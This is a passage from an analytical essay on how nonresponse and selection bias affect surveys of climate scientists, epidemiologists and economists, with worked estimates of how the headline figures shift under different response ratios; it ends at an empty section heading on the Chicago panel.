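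Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, argue for surveying a broad range of scientists. They point out that people have used the label "true expert" to exclude important voices, and that a very small group is more prone to self-selection and echo chambers. They sent a single statement about the cause of COVID-19 to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions, and 34% responded. The request usually came from a colleague at the same institution. On the cause of warming, the choice between a broad and a narrow group matters less than it did in 2009, because the broad group now agrees with the narrow one.

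### Whether sceptics answered more often

Stenhouse and colleagues saw possible reasons for bias in both directions. Sceptical AMS members might have ignored the survey because they felt marginalised, or answered it because they wanted the society's leaders to hear from them. The team could not tell which was true, so it compared its respondents with those in a 2005 survey of the membership. It called the two groups "quite similar", which seems to understate the differences. Of the later respondents, 52% had doctorates, compared with 38% in 2005, and 41% worked in research, compared with 31%. Part of the gap arises because the 2005 survey included students and the later one did not. If publishing researchers were over-represented by ten points, the overall agreement figure, also 52%, would be about two or three points too high, because members who publish agreed more often than those who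 don't.

Verheggen's survey provides a rare direct comparison of response rates by publicly stated opinion. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, which ran it, deliberately invited about 200 people who had signed public statements against mainstream climate science. PBL (2015) reports that they made up almost 5% of the respondents, or about 90 people. At least 45% of them therefore answered, about 1.6 times the 28% response rate among everyone else.

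These 90 respondents were too few to change the overall result much. Even if all of them rejected the mainstream explanation, reducing them to their share of the invitation list would raise agreement only from 85% to about 87%, and leaving them out would raise it to about 89%. About half had published on climate change only outside peer-reviewed journals, and Verheggen acknowledges in his *FAQ for the article “Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming”* that inviting such people somewhat magnified dissenting views.

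The comparison shows that a ratio well above 1 can occur among researchers when the most committed people on one side are invited. It doesn't show that sceptics in general answered more, because people who sign public statements are unusually vocal, and a geologist with private doubts may behave differently. Scientists who had signed statements calling for climate action might have been just as keen to answer, in which case the survey selected for interest in the topic rather than for opinion.

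### The Bray and von Storch surveys

The sociologist Dennis Bray and the climate scientist Hans von Storch have surveyed climate scientists repeatedly since 1996, with much less control over who took part. In *A Response to RealClimate Concerning A New Survey of Climate Scientists* (2008), they put the response rate for 1996 at about 30%. They could not calculate a rate for 2003 because they had sent a web link and password to several mailing lists. About 500 people answered.

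RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, reported that someone had sent the address and password for Bray and von Storch's 2003 survey to a mailing list of climate "sceptics". Bray and von Storch replied that they had used the password to limit the survey to members of their chosen lists, and that the 2003 results did not differ much from those of 1996. They did not say whether the password had spread further. The report of a leak comes from critics of the survey, and there is no count of how many sceptics used the password, if any did.

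Quiggin (2005), in *a request for help*, found that 29% of respondents disagreed that "climate change is mostly the result of anthropogenic causes". If the true figure among climate scientists was 20%, only about 56 outsiders who all disagreed would have been enough to raise it to 29%. The similarity to the 1996 results is only partly reassuring, because scientists' opinions may have shifted since then and a modest number of responses from outsiders could have hidden the change.

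It is also unclear what the 29% disagreed with. Quiggin was trying to trace a newspaper columnist's claim that a quarter of climate scientists doubted that humans had caused the warming of the past 150 years, but the survey had not asked about that period. A respondent thinking of the ice ages could reasonably deny that climate change is mostly human-caused while accepting that recent warming is.

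The later rounds went to named individuals, but fewer of them replied. In 2008, 375 of 2,059 people (18%) replied, with rates ranging from 10% to 27% depending on which list their names came from. In 2013, 286 of 4,491 (6%) replied. In *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* (2014), Bray and von Storch call this a convenience sample and argue that such rates are common in online surveys of specialists.

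Some nonrespondents may have objected to the survey itself. The blog post *trivial pursuits* (2015) describes receiving an invitation to the 2015 round and giving up near the start over "hopelessly vague" questions, such as how adequately climate models deal with clouds. RealClimate warned that scientists who see their answers misinterpreted will be less keen to take part next time. If sceptics like to quote a survey, mainstream scientists may be more likely to avoid it, which is the reverse of the worry about the ESPAI.

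### Counting papers instead of people

Researchers can avoid unit nonresponse by reading what scientists have published, because a database includes papers whether or not their authors would answer a survey. The historian Naomi Oreskes did this in 2004 with 928 abstracts on global climate change. According to Skeptical Science's summary, 75% accepted that humans were causing warming, 25% took no position and none disagreed.

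John Cook and colleagues applied the same approach to almost 12,000 abstracts in 2013. About 33% endorsed human-caused warming, fewer than 1% rejected it and 66% took no position. The famous 97% is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position.

Abstracts that state no position resemble item nonresponse. Nobody would expect a paper on glacier measurements to argue about the cause of warming, or a paper on earthquakes to argue for plate tectonics. The lack of a position is therefore weak evidence of doubt, but it isn't evidence of agreement either. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers, and about 14% replied. By their ratings, the share of papers without a position fell to 36%, and agreement among the rest was again 97%. These ratings are a helpful check on the team's reading of the abstracts, though they reintroduce unit nonresponse.

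Literature counts introduce other kinds of selection:

- A scientist with 40 papers counts 40 times and one with none doesn't count at all.
- Journals and reviewers decide what gets published, so any filter in the field affects the count directly.
- The search terms decide which papers are included. When Bray and von Storch invited the authors from Oreskes' list, some wrote back that they weren't climate scientists.
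- Somebody has to judge what each abstract implies. Cook's raters were volunteers in what Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, calls a citizen science project.

In 2014 the economist Richard Tol made several of these criticisms, arguing that the sample of papers was unrepresentative and the ratings inconsistent. He estimated that correcting the errors would lower the 97% to 91%. Cook's team replied that his correction implied about 300 more abstracts rejecting human-caused warming, which nobody had found. This is a strong reply because the abstracts are public and anyone could have searched them. Tol accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause, so the dispute was about the size of the majority.

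In 2016, Cook, Oreskes, Doran and others combined the surveys and literature counts and concluded that 90% to 100% of publishing climate scientists agreed. The title of Cook's *Consensus confirmed* (2016) gives the figure as "over 90%". Tol objected that many of the underlying results were lower. The team replied that those results came from surveying groups such as economic geologists, or from counting papers that took no position as disagreement. The dispute was now about who counts as an expert, which higher response rates could not settle.

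These studies are less independent than their number suggests, because Cook also co-wrote Verheggen's survey and the 2021 one. A separate team at Cornell University later examined 88,125 studies and put agreement above 99.9%, according to Hoptown Chronicle's *Meteorologists and economic geologists join other earth scientists*. That figure is higher partly because it is based on how few papers reject human-caused warming, so papers that take no position don't lower it.

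### Petitions without a denominator

The Oregon Petition, which began circulating in 1998, has more than 31,000 signatures from Americans who say they have at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific field. It denies there is convincing evidence that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic heating. Campaigners have used the number of signatures to argue that scientists are divided.

The total can't show that, because a petition has no response rate. If ten million Americans were eligible, the signatories would be about 0.3% of them, but most of the others probably never saw it. The petition shows that at least some thousands of people with science degrees hold this view, provided that the signatures are genuine, which isn't always safe to assume. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes a similar earlier document, the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which had 105 signatories.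 Many worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied signing it.

### How much warming scientists expect

The Oregon Petition is about whether warming will be catastrophic, whereas the 97% figures are about its cause. A scientist can be certain that humans are warming the planet and still expect the result to be manageable. Surveys about severity are more relevant to a comparison with AI risk, and they show much less agreement.

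In three surveys, authors of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, said how much warming they expect by 2100. *Nature* surveyed authors of the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science. Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) surveyed authors from all the IPCC's working groups in late 2022 for *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*. *The Guardian* contacted lead authors and review editors, and Table.Media (2024) reports how many replied.

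| Survey of IPCC authors | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Expected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2021 | 233 | 92 | 39% | 60% thought 3°C or more likely |
| Wynes and colleagues, 2022 | 909 | 211 | 23% | 58% saw at least a 50% chance of 3°C |
| The Guardian, 2024 | 843 | 380 | 45% | 77% expected at least 2.5°C |

The IPCC publishes its authors' names, which gives surveys of them an unusually good sampling frame. The first two surveys also got similar results despite different response rates. This is weak evidence against nonresponse bias, since both surveys could be biased in the same way.

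Wynes and colleagues weighted their sample by sex, continent and working group, which barely changed the averages. For example, the mean year in which respondents expected the world to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions changed from 2090 to 2088. As with the AI surveys, this doesn't show whether pessimists were more likely to respond.

Their survey provides indirect evidence about whether pessimistic authors were more likely to respond, because it asked respondents to estimate their peers' average answers as well as give their own. If the respondents were unusually pessimistic and knew their colleagues' views, they should have said that their colleagues expected less warming. The median was 2.7°C for both their own answers and their estimates of their peers' answers. They thought their colleagues were slightly more optimistic about net zero, with a median year of 2070 instead of 2075.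 This evidence is weak because people tend to assume that others think as they do, and respondents who expected a lot of warming also thought their peers did.

Data cleaning can also remove opinions from one end of the range. In the survey by Wynes and colleagues, some respondents entered years such as 9999 for net zero because the form didn't let them answer "never". The team treated five such answers as missing, although the people who gave them were probably among the most pessimistic in the sample. Excluding five out of 211 would hardly move a median, but the same rule could matter in a survey where more people reject the question's premise.

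Measurement may be a bigger problem than nonresponse here. The respondents expected net zero by 2075, which is consistent with about 2°C of warming in the IPCC's scenarios, yet they also expected 2.7°C. Both forecasts depend partly on what governments will do, which climate scientists have less expertise in than physics. Predicting the economic damage from a given amount of warming is more a question for economists.

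UC San Diego describes a survey of more than 9,000 scientists in 115 countries, 83% of whom said climate change worried them. When asked what they were personally doing about it, many reported flying less or eating less meat. Scientists who have made such changes seem more likely than others to fill in a questionnaire about them.

The next table applies the selection ratio *k* to results about cause and severity, this time comparing people who agree with a statement to those who don't.

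| Survey result | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth scientists, 2019: warming mostly human-caused | 95% | 91% | 87% | 83% | 77% |
| AMS members, 2012: warming mostly human-caused | 68% | 52% | 42% | 35% | 27% |
| IPCC authors, 2024: at least 2.5°C | 87% | 77% | 69% | 63% | 53% |
| IPCC authors, 2022: at least a 50% chance of 3°C | 73% | 58% | 48% | 41% | 32% |

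With a ratio of 3, a large majority of Earth scientists would still accept a human cause, but a ratio of 1.5 would turn the 2022 majority of IPCC authors into a minority. The result for Earth scientists is robust only because ratios far above 3 are implausible. High agreement does not narrow the worst-case bounds, which run from 21% to 98% for the 2019 survey.

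## Surveys of epidemiologists and other health researchers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and journalists wanted to know what epidemiologists thought about questions that were only weeks old, while the public was already arguing over the answers. Selection bias could easily be worse here than in surveys about the climate, because the researchers who knew most about the pandemic had the least time for questionnaires, and some who spoke publicly received threats.

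However, the main surveys of health researchers on contested questions provide almost no information about the opinions of people who did not answer, so the size of any selection ratio must mostly be inferred.

### Two open letters about lockdowns

In October 2020, two groups of scientists published rival open letters. The Great Barrington Declaration argued for "focused protection" of people at high risk instead of lockdowns. The John Snow Memorandum, which first appeared in *The Lancet*, called for controlling the spread of the virus until vaccines and treatments arrived.

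People used both letters to show how much scientific support each strategy had. Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* gave an early count of more than 6,900 scientists and healthcare professionals who had signed the Memorandum. The Declaration had more than 12,000 signatures from medical and public health scientists and 36,000 from medical practitioners. Its lead was about seven to one with the practitioners included and less than two to one without them, although the Memorandum's total still included healthcare professionals.

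Neither ratio shows how the field divided. The ratio of signatures equals the ratio of supporters multiplied by the ratio of their chances of signing. A lead of seven to one could mean that the Declaration had seven times as many supporters, that the field was evenly split and the Declaration's supporters were seven times as likely to sign, or that they were outnumbered two to one and were 14 times as likely to sign. A 14-fold difference would be hard to believe in an emailed survey, but people can only sign a letter they have heard of, and one campaign may reach far more of its supporters than another. As with the Oregon Petition on climate change, nobody knows how many eligible people saw either letter.

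Many scientists may also have agreed with neither letter. An epidemiologist who wanted schools open and bars closed, for example, had nothing to sign.

Signatures can be an unreliable guide even to what the signatories think. Just before the Declaration appeared, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020) that junior researchers may feel they have to sign a letter their superiors support. He cited a survey of people who had signed a letter against the use of "statistical significance". Several had not read the letter before it was published, and many disagreed with some of its points.

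Respectful Insolence's *The Great Barrington Declaration* (2020) compared the Declaration to the tobacco industry's lists of friendly doctors, and called the technique a "magnified minority", in which a long list of names makes a field look more divided than it is. That can happen, but one would need a survey of the field, not just the signatures, to know whether the Declaration's supporters were a minority.

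### Comparing the signatories' citations

In *Citation impact and social media visibility*, Ioannidis (2022), who had signed neither letter, set out to test whether the Declaration was a minority view among experts. He looked up the key signatories in a database of the most-cited scientists, roughly the top 2% in each field, and counted their Twitter followers.

| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
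|---|---|---|
| Key signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Among the most-cited scientists | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Most-cited scientists whose main field is epidemiology | 1 | 1 |
| Most-cited scientists in a random 30 from a longer list | 5 | 3 |
| Key signatories with a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Median Twitter followers | 0 | 31,600 |

Ioannidis concluded that many eminent scientists had signed each letter, and that the Memorandum's "Twitter firepower" may have made its view seem dominant. He thought the citation data clearly contradicted that impression.

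Ioannidis measured how eminent the signatories of the two letters were, which doesn't show how experts divided. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2022) pointed out in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* that answering that question would require some measure of expert opinion. The database covers 9,540 authors in epidemiology, so the top 2% would be about 190 people, but only two of the most-cited key signatories had epidemiology as their main field. Ioannidis also noted that the vast majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither letter.

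Much of the criticism was about Ioannidis's use of the "Kardashian index", which Hall (2014) had proposed in *The Kardashian index* for comparing a scientist's Twitter following with their citations. The blogger Orac (2022), in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian*, objected that the index had always been satire and that neither Ioannidis nor his reviewers seemed to have noticed. Gelman at first took the paper for a joke, until his readers persuaded him that it was at least partly serious. These objections weaken the comparison of Twitter accounts, but the citation counts would be no better as evidence of expert opinion without the index.

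### The survey on the origin of COVID-19

Scientists also disagreed publicly about whether the virus had spread naturally from animals to people or escaped through a research accident. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, commissioned a survey of what experts thought in private. For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues invited 1,138 experts, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, and got usable answers from 168 (15%) in 47 countries.

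The team set the number of experts from each of six regions according to the region's scientific output. It also used snowball sampling, letting invitees recommend others. It paid respondents through a separate registration so that nobody could link names to answers. To protect scientists from retaliation, it excluded countries that the advocacy group Freedom House rates as "not free", including China and Russia. The results therefore do not cover virologists in China, where the pandemic began, and a higher response rate would not have changed that.

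Respondents gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% (median 90%) and a research accident an average of 21%. Of the 168 respondents, 136 (81%) thought a natural origin was more than 50% likely.

The main report does not record how many of the other 970 people declined, ignored the invitation or gave unusable answers. Selection could plausibly have worked in both directions. Virologists might have avoided the subject because a laboratory accident would bring new restrictions on their work, or they might have answered to defend their field. Experts who considered the matter settled may have seen no point in another survey.

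The selection ratio *k* here is the chance that an expert who favours a natural origin answers, divided by the chance for everyone else.

| Selection ratio *k* | Experts who think a natural origin more than 50% likely | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 81% | 19% |
| 2 | 68% | 32% |
| 3 | 59% | 41% |
| 4.25 | 50% | 50% |

The majority for a natural origin is fairly safe, since it would disappear only if *k* were above four. The size of the minority is much less certain. If *k* is between one half and two, the minority is between a ninth and a third of experts, not counting a margin of sampling error of about six points.

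In *Specialist Opinion*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group critical of risky virus research, called it "huge" that 21% favoured a research accident. He inferred that a silent minority would speak out if guaranteed anonymity. But 21% is the average probability respondents gave to an accident, and 19% of respondents gave at least a 50% probability to something other than a natural origin. His inference may still be right, but to test it, the team would have had to ask some experts the same question with their names attached.

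According to Medical Brief, other critics objected that snowball sampling could skew the results if scientists recommended people who agreed with them. This concern is reasonable. The team could check it by comparing the answers of people it recruited directly with those of people whom others recommended, if the anonymous data include how each person was recruited.

The survey also asked respondents which studies of the virus's origin they knew, and included a made-up paper as an attention check. A third said they were familiar with the made-up paper, while only 22% knew of DEFUSE, a 2018 research proposal that supporters of the laboratory hypothesis consider important. Seth Baum, GCRI's director and one of the survey's authors, called the answers about the fake paper "curious", but said that familiarity with the studies was not significantly correlated with opinions about the origin. Some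 respondents may have misremembered a plausible title, and others may have ticked boxes carelessly to get the payment. Payment could therefore reduce selection on interest but also bring in less careful answers.

Ackerman and colleagues found no significant difference between virologists' and epidemiologists' views on the origin, but with 74 virologists and 78 epidemiologists, they could well have missed a gap of ten percentage points. The two groups did differ on how likely a laboratory accident was to cause the next pandemic. Virologists put the chance at 8% on average, and epidemiologists put it at 21%. The mix of specialities among respondents therefore affects the results for some questions more than for others.

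Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024) describes a survey of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, who also favoured a natural origin. They often based their estimates on the history of natural pandemics and laboratory leaks. Because they had no careers in virology to protect, their agreement with the experts is some evidence against the idea that self-interest produced the experts' majority. The evidence is limited because forecasters also read what virologists publish and may defer to them.

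The survey describes opinion as of early 2024, and the debate has continued. In *The Contentious Origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Domingo reviewed studies published up to January 2025 and found strong support for a natural origin. A manuscript by Weissman (2026) disputes the evidence that the outbreak began at a market in Wuhan. Neither work measures how many experts have changed their minds since the survey.

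### The New York Times polls

In June 2020, *The New York Times* asked epidemiologists when they expected to resume 20 everyday activities, such as flying and hugging friends. The newspaper invited about 6,000 people, including the membership of the Society for Epidemiologic Research, according to Patient Care Online's *511 epidemiologists weigh in on resuming 20 everyday activities*. Of those invited, 511 (about 8.5%) answered.

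This was a convenience sample of those who replied. The *Times* was fairly careful to describe the results as the respondents' personal opinions, not as guidelines for the public. But a headline about "511 epidemiologists" sounds like the judgment of the profession, and readers had no way to know how the other 5,500, who didn't reply, were living.

Time pressure may have affected who responded to this poll more than it did in any of the AI surveys. Epidemiologists advising governments or running hospital studies in June 2020 were probably less likely to answer a newspaper's questionnaire than colleagues who study diet or cancer. The poll would then have understated caution if the busiest epidemiologists were also the most cautious, or overstated it if they were more relaxed because they knew the risks better.

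ABS-CBN's *How 700 epidemiologists are living now, and what they think is next* describes an informal survey of 700 epidemiologists that the *Times* conducted later in the year. Half said they would not change their behaviour until at least 70% of the population had been vaccinated. If epidemiologists who felt that way were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, the true share was 40%. Changes between the two polls are also hard to interpret, because different kinds of epidemiologists may have responded each time.

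### Life scientists and dangerous research

A survey from before the pandemic is a better model of how to report a low response rate. The US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed life scientists about "dual-use" research, which has legitimate purposes but could also help bioterrorists. The National Research Council's *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* reports that they emailed 10,000 AAAS members between August and October 2007, with six reminders. Of the 10,000, 1,570 (15.7%) completed the questionnaire and another 384 answered part of it.

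AAAS had about 65,000 members in the life sciences but email addresses for only 24,194 of them, so the sampling frame left out almost two-thirds. Of the people invited, 2,713 visited the survey's website, and 759 of those (28%) left without answering anything, compared with 15% in the 2023 ESPAI. The AAAS invitation had named the subject, so some people may have visited out of curiosity and left when they saw 35 questions.

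The committee responsible for the survey considered three ways to study nonresponse bias, and could use none of them:

- It could not compare respondents with nonrespondents, because AAAS had separated members' names from the survey records to protect their anonymity.
- It knew of no similar survey of a broad sample of life scientists to compare the results with.
- It could not follow up with nonrespondents, because it didn't know who they were and lacked the money.

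The committee therefore reported the raw answers without generalising to AAAS members, let alone all life scientists. It said that the size of the bias was unknown and that the survey should generate hypotheses "rather than providing conclusive results".

The committee also explained how bias might have arisen, using what Robert Groves calls a common-cause model, in which one trait affects both the chance of answering and the answers. Scientists who work with "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates, might be more interested in the survey and also more willing to accept regulation, which would make the survey overstate support for regulation. One hint that this happened is that so many respondents said they had worked with select agents that the committee could explain the number only by a misunderstood question or by bias in who chose to answer.

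Academics also seem to have been over-represented, at 71% of employed respondents compared with 54% of the sampling frame. The two figures used different categories, however, and a professor at a medical school might count as "healthcare" in AAAS's records. If the categories were the same, academics would have been about twice as likely to answer as everyone else. If everyone in AAAS's healthcare category were really an academic, the ratio would fall to about 1.4.

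The Federation of American Scientists' *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released* reports that the microbiologist Ronald Atlas, presenting the results, said some respondents had already changed their research because of concern about misuse. That finding holds regardless of who did not respond, but such scientists could be much rarer in the field than in the sample.

Strict anonymity prevented the committee from studying nonrespondents, but a survey can protect its respondents and still allow such a study. An independent office could record who had answered, but not what they said, and publish only totals for each speciality and employer. Because the GCRI survey had a separate registration process, whoever holds the registration list might be able to check whether virologists, or scientists who had taken a public position on the origin, registered more often than others.

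### Harassment and anonymous surveys

Anonymity was worth protecting because scientists who spoke publicly about COVID-19 were often abused for it. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who had done so, and 321 replied. Of these, 22% reported threats of physical or sexual violence and 15% reported death threats, according to The Medical Republic's *Scientists endure a pandemic of abuse*. Times Higher Education reported that those who described the most frequent attacks were the most likely to say the attacks had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media. Even so, 85% described their dealings with the media as always or mostly positive.

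Scientists who had received threats had more reason to answer *Nature*'s survey. If they were twice as likely to respond as other scientists, the true share who had received threats of violence was about 12%, not the 22% the survey found. But *Nature* asked only scientists who had spoken publicly, so it missed anyone whom fear had kept silent from the start. The survey is good evidence that harassment discouraged some scientists from speaking, but it can't show how many.

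The effect is probably weaker in anonymous surveys. Scientists who appear on television attach their names and faces to their opinions, whereas respondents to the GCRI survey did not. Harassment might even make an anonymous survey more attractive, as the only safe place to express an unpopular view. But anonymity helps only if people believe in it, and some of the federal scientists in the UCS survey wrote to check that its link was safe.

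It is also unclear whose opinions a survey would miss if fear kept some researchers from responding. Ioannidis described attacks on supporters of the Great Barrington Declaration and on Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, who needed bodyguards. If scientists on both sides are equally afraid, a survey loses vocal people from both, and the average may hardly change.

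Surveyors could measure the effect by telling a random half of the people on a list that the survey is anonymous, and the other half that the team will keep their names confidential. If fear keeps people with one opinion from answering, that opinion should be more common among respondents in the anonymous group. But anonymity may also make people answer more frankly, so the team would again need some earlier sign of people's opinions, such as a signature on either of the 2020 letters.

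## Surveys of economists

Economists have surveyed each other on contested questions in three main ways. Some pick a small panel and interview its members, and others email everyone who has published on the subject. The University of Chicago keeps a standing panel, whose members answer regularly under their own names. Nearly everyone on a small or standing panel answers, but the choice of members can distort the result as much as a low response rate can.

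Climate change is a good subject for comparing the first two designs because economists have used both to ask almost the same question about how much income the world would lose from a given amount of warming.

### A panel of nineteen

Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, reported in-depth interviews with 19 natural and social scientists about the economic damage from warming. Eighteen of the 19 (95%) estimated how much output the world would lose if it warmed by 3°C by 2090, and one did not complete this part. The mean estimate was 3.6% and the median was 1.9%. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reprinted the individual answers.

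The average was 13.0% among natural scientists, 6.6% among environmental economists and 1.5% among the rest, who were mostly mainstream economists. The natural scientists' average appears to come from two people, who answered 21% and 5%. The next table shows how the mean would change if different members were chosen.

| Who is on the panel | Mean expected loss from 3°C of warming |
|---|---|
| The 18 who answered | 3.6% |
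| The same people without the two natural scientists | 2.4% |
| The same people without the three highest and three lowest answers | 1.8% |
| Mainstream economists and other social scientists only | 1.5% |
| All three groups, with equal weight | 7.0% |
| Natural scientists only | 13.0% |

Nordhaus used the method in the third row, a trimmed mean, in later work. One argument for trimming is that the single answer of 21% raises the panel's mean by a percentage point. But trimming removed all the natural scientists, as Roughgarden and Schneider point out, so it had the same effect as if those scientists had refused to be interviewed.

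The choice of group also affects policy recommendations. Roughgarden and Schneider put the panel's answers into Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, which had originally produced a recommended tax of about $5 per ton of carbon in 1995. With the natural scientists' typical estimates, the recommended taxes were about six times as high.

### Emailing everyone who has published

A mass survey avoids handpicking by inviting everyone who meets a written rule. For *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change*, Howard and Sylvan (2021) invited 2,169 economists who had published on climate change in 45 leading journals since 1994. Of these, 738 (34%) took part, and 74% of participants said that "immediate and drastic action is necessary". If only half of the invited economists held this view, those who did would have to have been about 2.8 times as likely to respond as those who did not.

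The survey also asked for numbers, which far fewer people gave.

| Question | Answers | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| General view of climate change | 738 | 34% |
| Whether net-zero targets are worth the cost | 571 | 26% |
| Damage from warming | 276–301 | 13–14% |
| Effect of adaptation on damage | 224–229 | 10–11% |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 212–222 | 10% |

Only about one in eight of the economists invited estimated the damage from 3°C of warming, so the published response rate of 34% is little help in judging how representative those estimates are. The median estimate was a 5% loss of world output in 2075. Howard and Sylvan argue that even a 10% response represents more than 200 economists, but a large number of answers doesn't reduce nonresponse bias.

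Howard and Sylvan's checks are more useful. Early and late respondents gave similar forecasts, although the survey was open for only 11 days, so even the late respondents were hardly reluctant. Howard and Sylvan also sent separate copies of the survey to economists with one relevant publication and those with several, and to authors in different types of journal. This let them calculate each group's response rate without tracking individuals. The rates were generally similar, and weighting for the differences barely changed the results.

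The mean expected loss from 3°C of warming was 5.3% among respondents who had published in top general economics journals (56 answers) and 10.2% among those who had published only in environmental journals, or in environmental and development journals (204 answers). As in Nordhaus's panel, environmental economists expected more damage than mainstream ones, so a survey limited to the general journals would have produced a much lower figure.

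Changes in the list of journals also complicate comparisons over time. In 2009, about half of roughly 300 authors from the top 25 economics journals answered a forerunner of this survey, according to NYU School of Law's *Institute for Policy Integrity survey shows top economists agree on climate change*. Howard and Sylvan (2016), in *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd*, added environmental journals, and 365 of 1,103 people (33%) answered. The 2021 survey added development journals. Between the last two rounds, the share calling for drastic action rose from 50% to 74%. The longer list can't plausibly explain the whole increase. If the earlier authors made up half of the 2021 respondents and had not changed their minds, about 98% of the newcomers would have had to call for drastic action.

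### How cleaning the data can change the result

For *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) sent a similar survey to 6,833 researchers with highly cited publications on climate change, including natural scientists. He used their answers to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. About 1,000 people responded (14.6%), but he discarded about 400 responses that were incomplete or made no sense, which left usable answers from about 9% of those invited.

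Pindyck then removed people with extreme answers to two of the questions. He also made separate estimates for people who rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or more out of 5. The ranges in the next table come from fitting three probability distributions to the answers.

| Answers included | Number | Share of those invited | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the 5th and 95th percentiles | 534 | 7.8% | $209–295 |
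| Between the 10th and 90th percentiles | 409 | 6.0% | $147–243 |
| Confident respondents, 5th to 95th percentiles | 230 | 3.4% | $108–138 |
| Confident respondents, 10th to 90th percentiles | 212 | 3.1% | $67–86 |

The estimate in the last row is less than a third of the one in the first, although both come from the same survey. Even the lowest estimate is well above the roughly $40 that the US government was using, so Pindyck's data cleaning affects the size of the gap but not its direction.

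The confident respondents had lower estimates mainly because they gave lower probabilities of extreme damage. If Pindyck had offered a "no opinion" option, many less confident respondents might have chosen it, and his main estimate might have been about half as high. In surveys about AI, such an option could have the opposite effect. In the 2023 ESPAI, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median probability of extinction than those who had thought little about it.

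Pindyck hoped that better-informed people had been more likely to respond, but worried that people with strong views had responded instead and exaggerated their answers to influence policy. He couldn't test either possibility because his confidentiality rules prevented him from keeping any information that might identify respondents. Separate surveys, like Howard and Sylvan's, would have let him compare response rates by field without breaking those rules.

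### Economists who replied without giving a number

The best evidence on why economists decline to answer surveys comes from a survey about discount rates, which governments use to compare costs today with benefits in the distant future. At 2%, preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today, but at 3% it is worth only about $52,000.

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, invited 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They received 185 numerical responses (30%), and 12 more people sent only comments. Another 27 wrote to explain why they would not answer. Most said they lacked the expertise, while others cited a lack of time or confidentiality rules at central banks.

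The team then chose 60 nonrespondents at random and followed up by email and telephone, a small version of double sampling. Of these, 38 (63%) replied, but 24 only explained why they had not responded. Eleven mentioned lack of time and ten lack of expertise. The other 14 provided numbers, and 13 of those recommended a discount rate.

| Group | Discount rates given | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
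| All original respondents | 181 | 2.3% | 2% |
| Answered the first email | 58 | 2.0% | 2% |
| Answered after a reminder | 123 | 2.4% | 2% |
| Random nonrespondents who gave a rate | 13 | 2.0% | 2% |
| Members of a US government advisory panel | 11 | 2.6% | 3% |

The two checks on nonresponse suggest biases in opposite directions. Late respondents recommended higher rates than early ones, which suggests that nonrespondents would recommend even higher ones, but the nonrespondents who answered the follow-up recommended lower rates. Neither difference is statistically significant, and with only 13 answers the follow-up mean has a margin of error of almost a percentage point. Drupp and colleagues reasonably conclude that they found no large bias in one direction. But more than three-quarters of the 60 people followed up never gave a number, so the follow-up cannot rule out a moderate bias.

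The last row again shows the effect of choosing a small panel. Twelve of the 13 economists who had advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on discounting took part in the survey, and 11 of them recommended a rate. If the agency had relied on their median, it would have used 3% instead of the wider group's 2%.

In their *Online appendix to Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp and colleagues report that environmental economists made up 48% of respondents but only 33% of nonrespondents. The discount rates that environmental economists recommended did not differ significantly from those of other economists. Europeans were also over-represented and recommended lower rates, but correcting for this would raise the overall mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

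The ten people who said they lacked expertise may not have belonged in the target population. Drupp and colleagues wanted the views of experts on discounting, but their list inevitably included co-authors who had worked on some other part of a paper. If a sixth of all nonrespondents lacked expertise, as the follow-up suggests, excluding them would raise the response rate from 30% to about 33%. In a survey meant to describe all AI researchers, however, someone who feels unqualified to estimate the risk of extinction does belong in the target population, and "I don't know" is one of the views the survey is meant to describe.

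A much shorter questionnaire can get many more replies. Martin Weitzman emailed about 2,800 economists a single question about the discount rate for climate policy, and Howard and Sylvan put his response rate at about 77%. About 12% of those who replied objected to the question, so he heard from people who might have ignored a longer survey. The median answer was 3%, but Weitzman surveyed economists in general, more than a decade before Drupp and colleagues surveyed specialists. The difference in response rates therefore may not explain the gap between their results.

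### The Chicago panel

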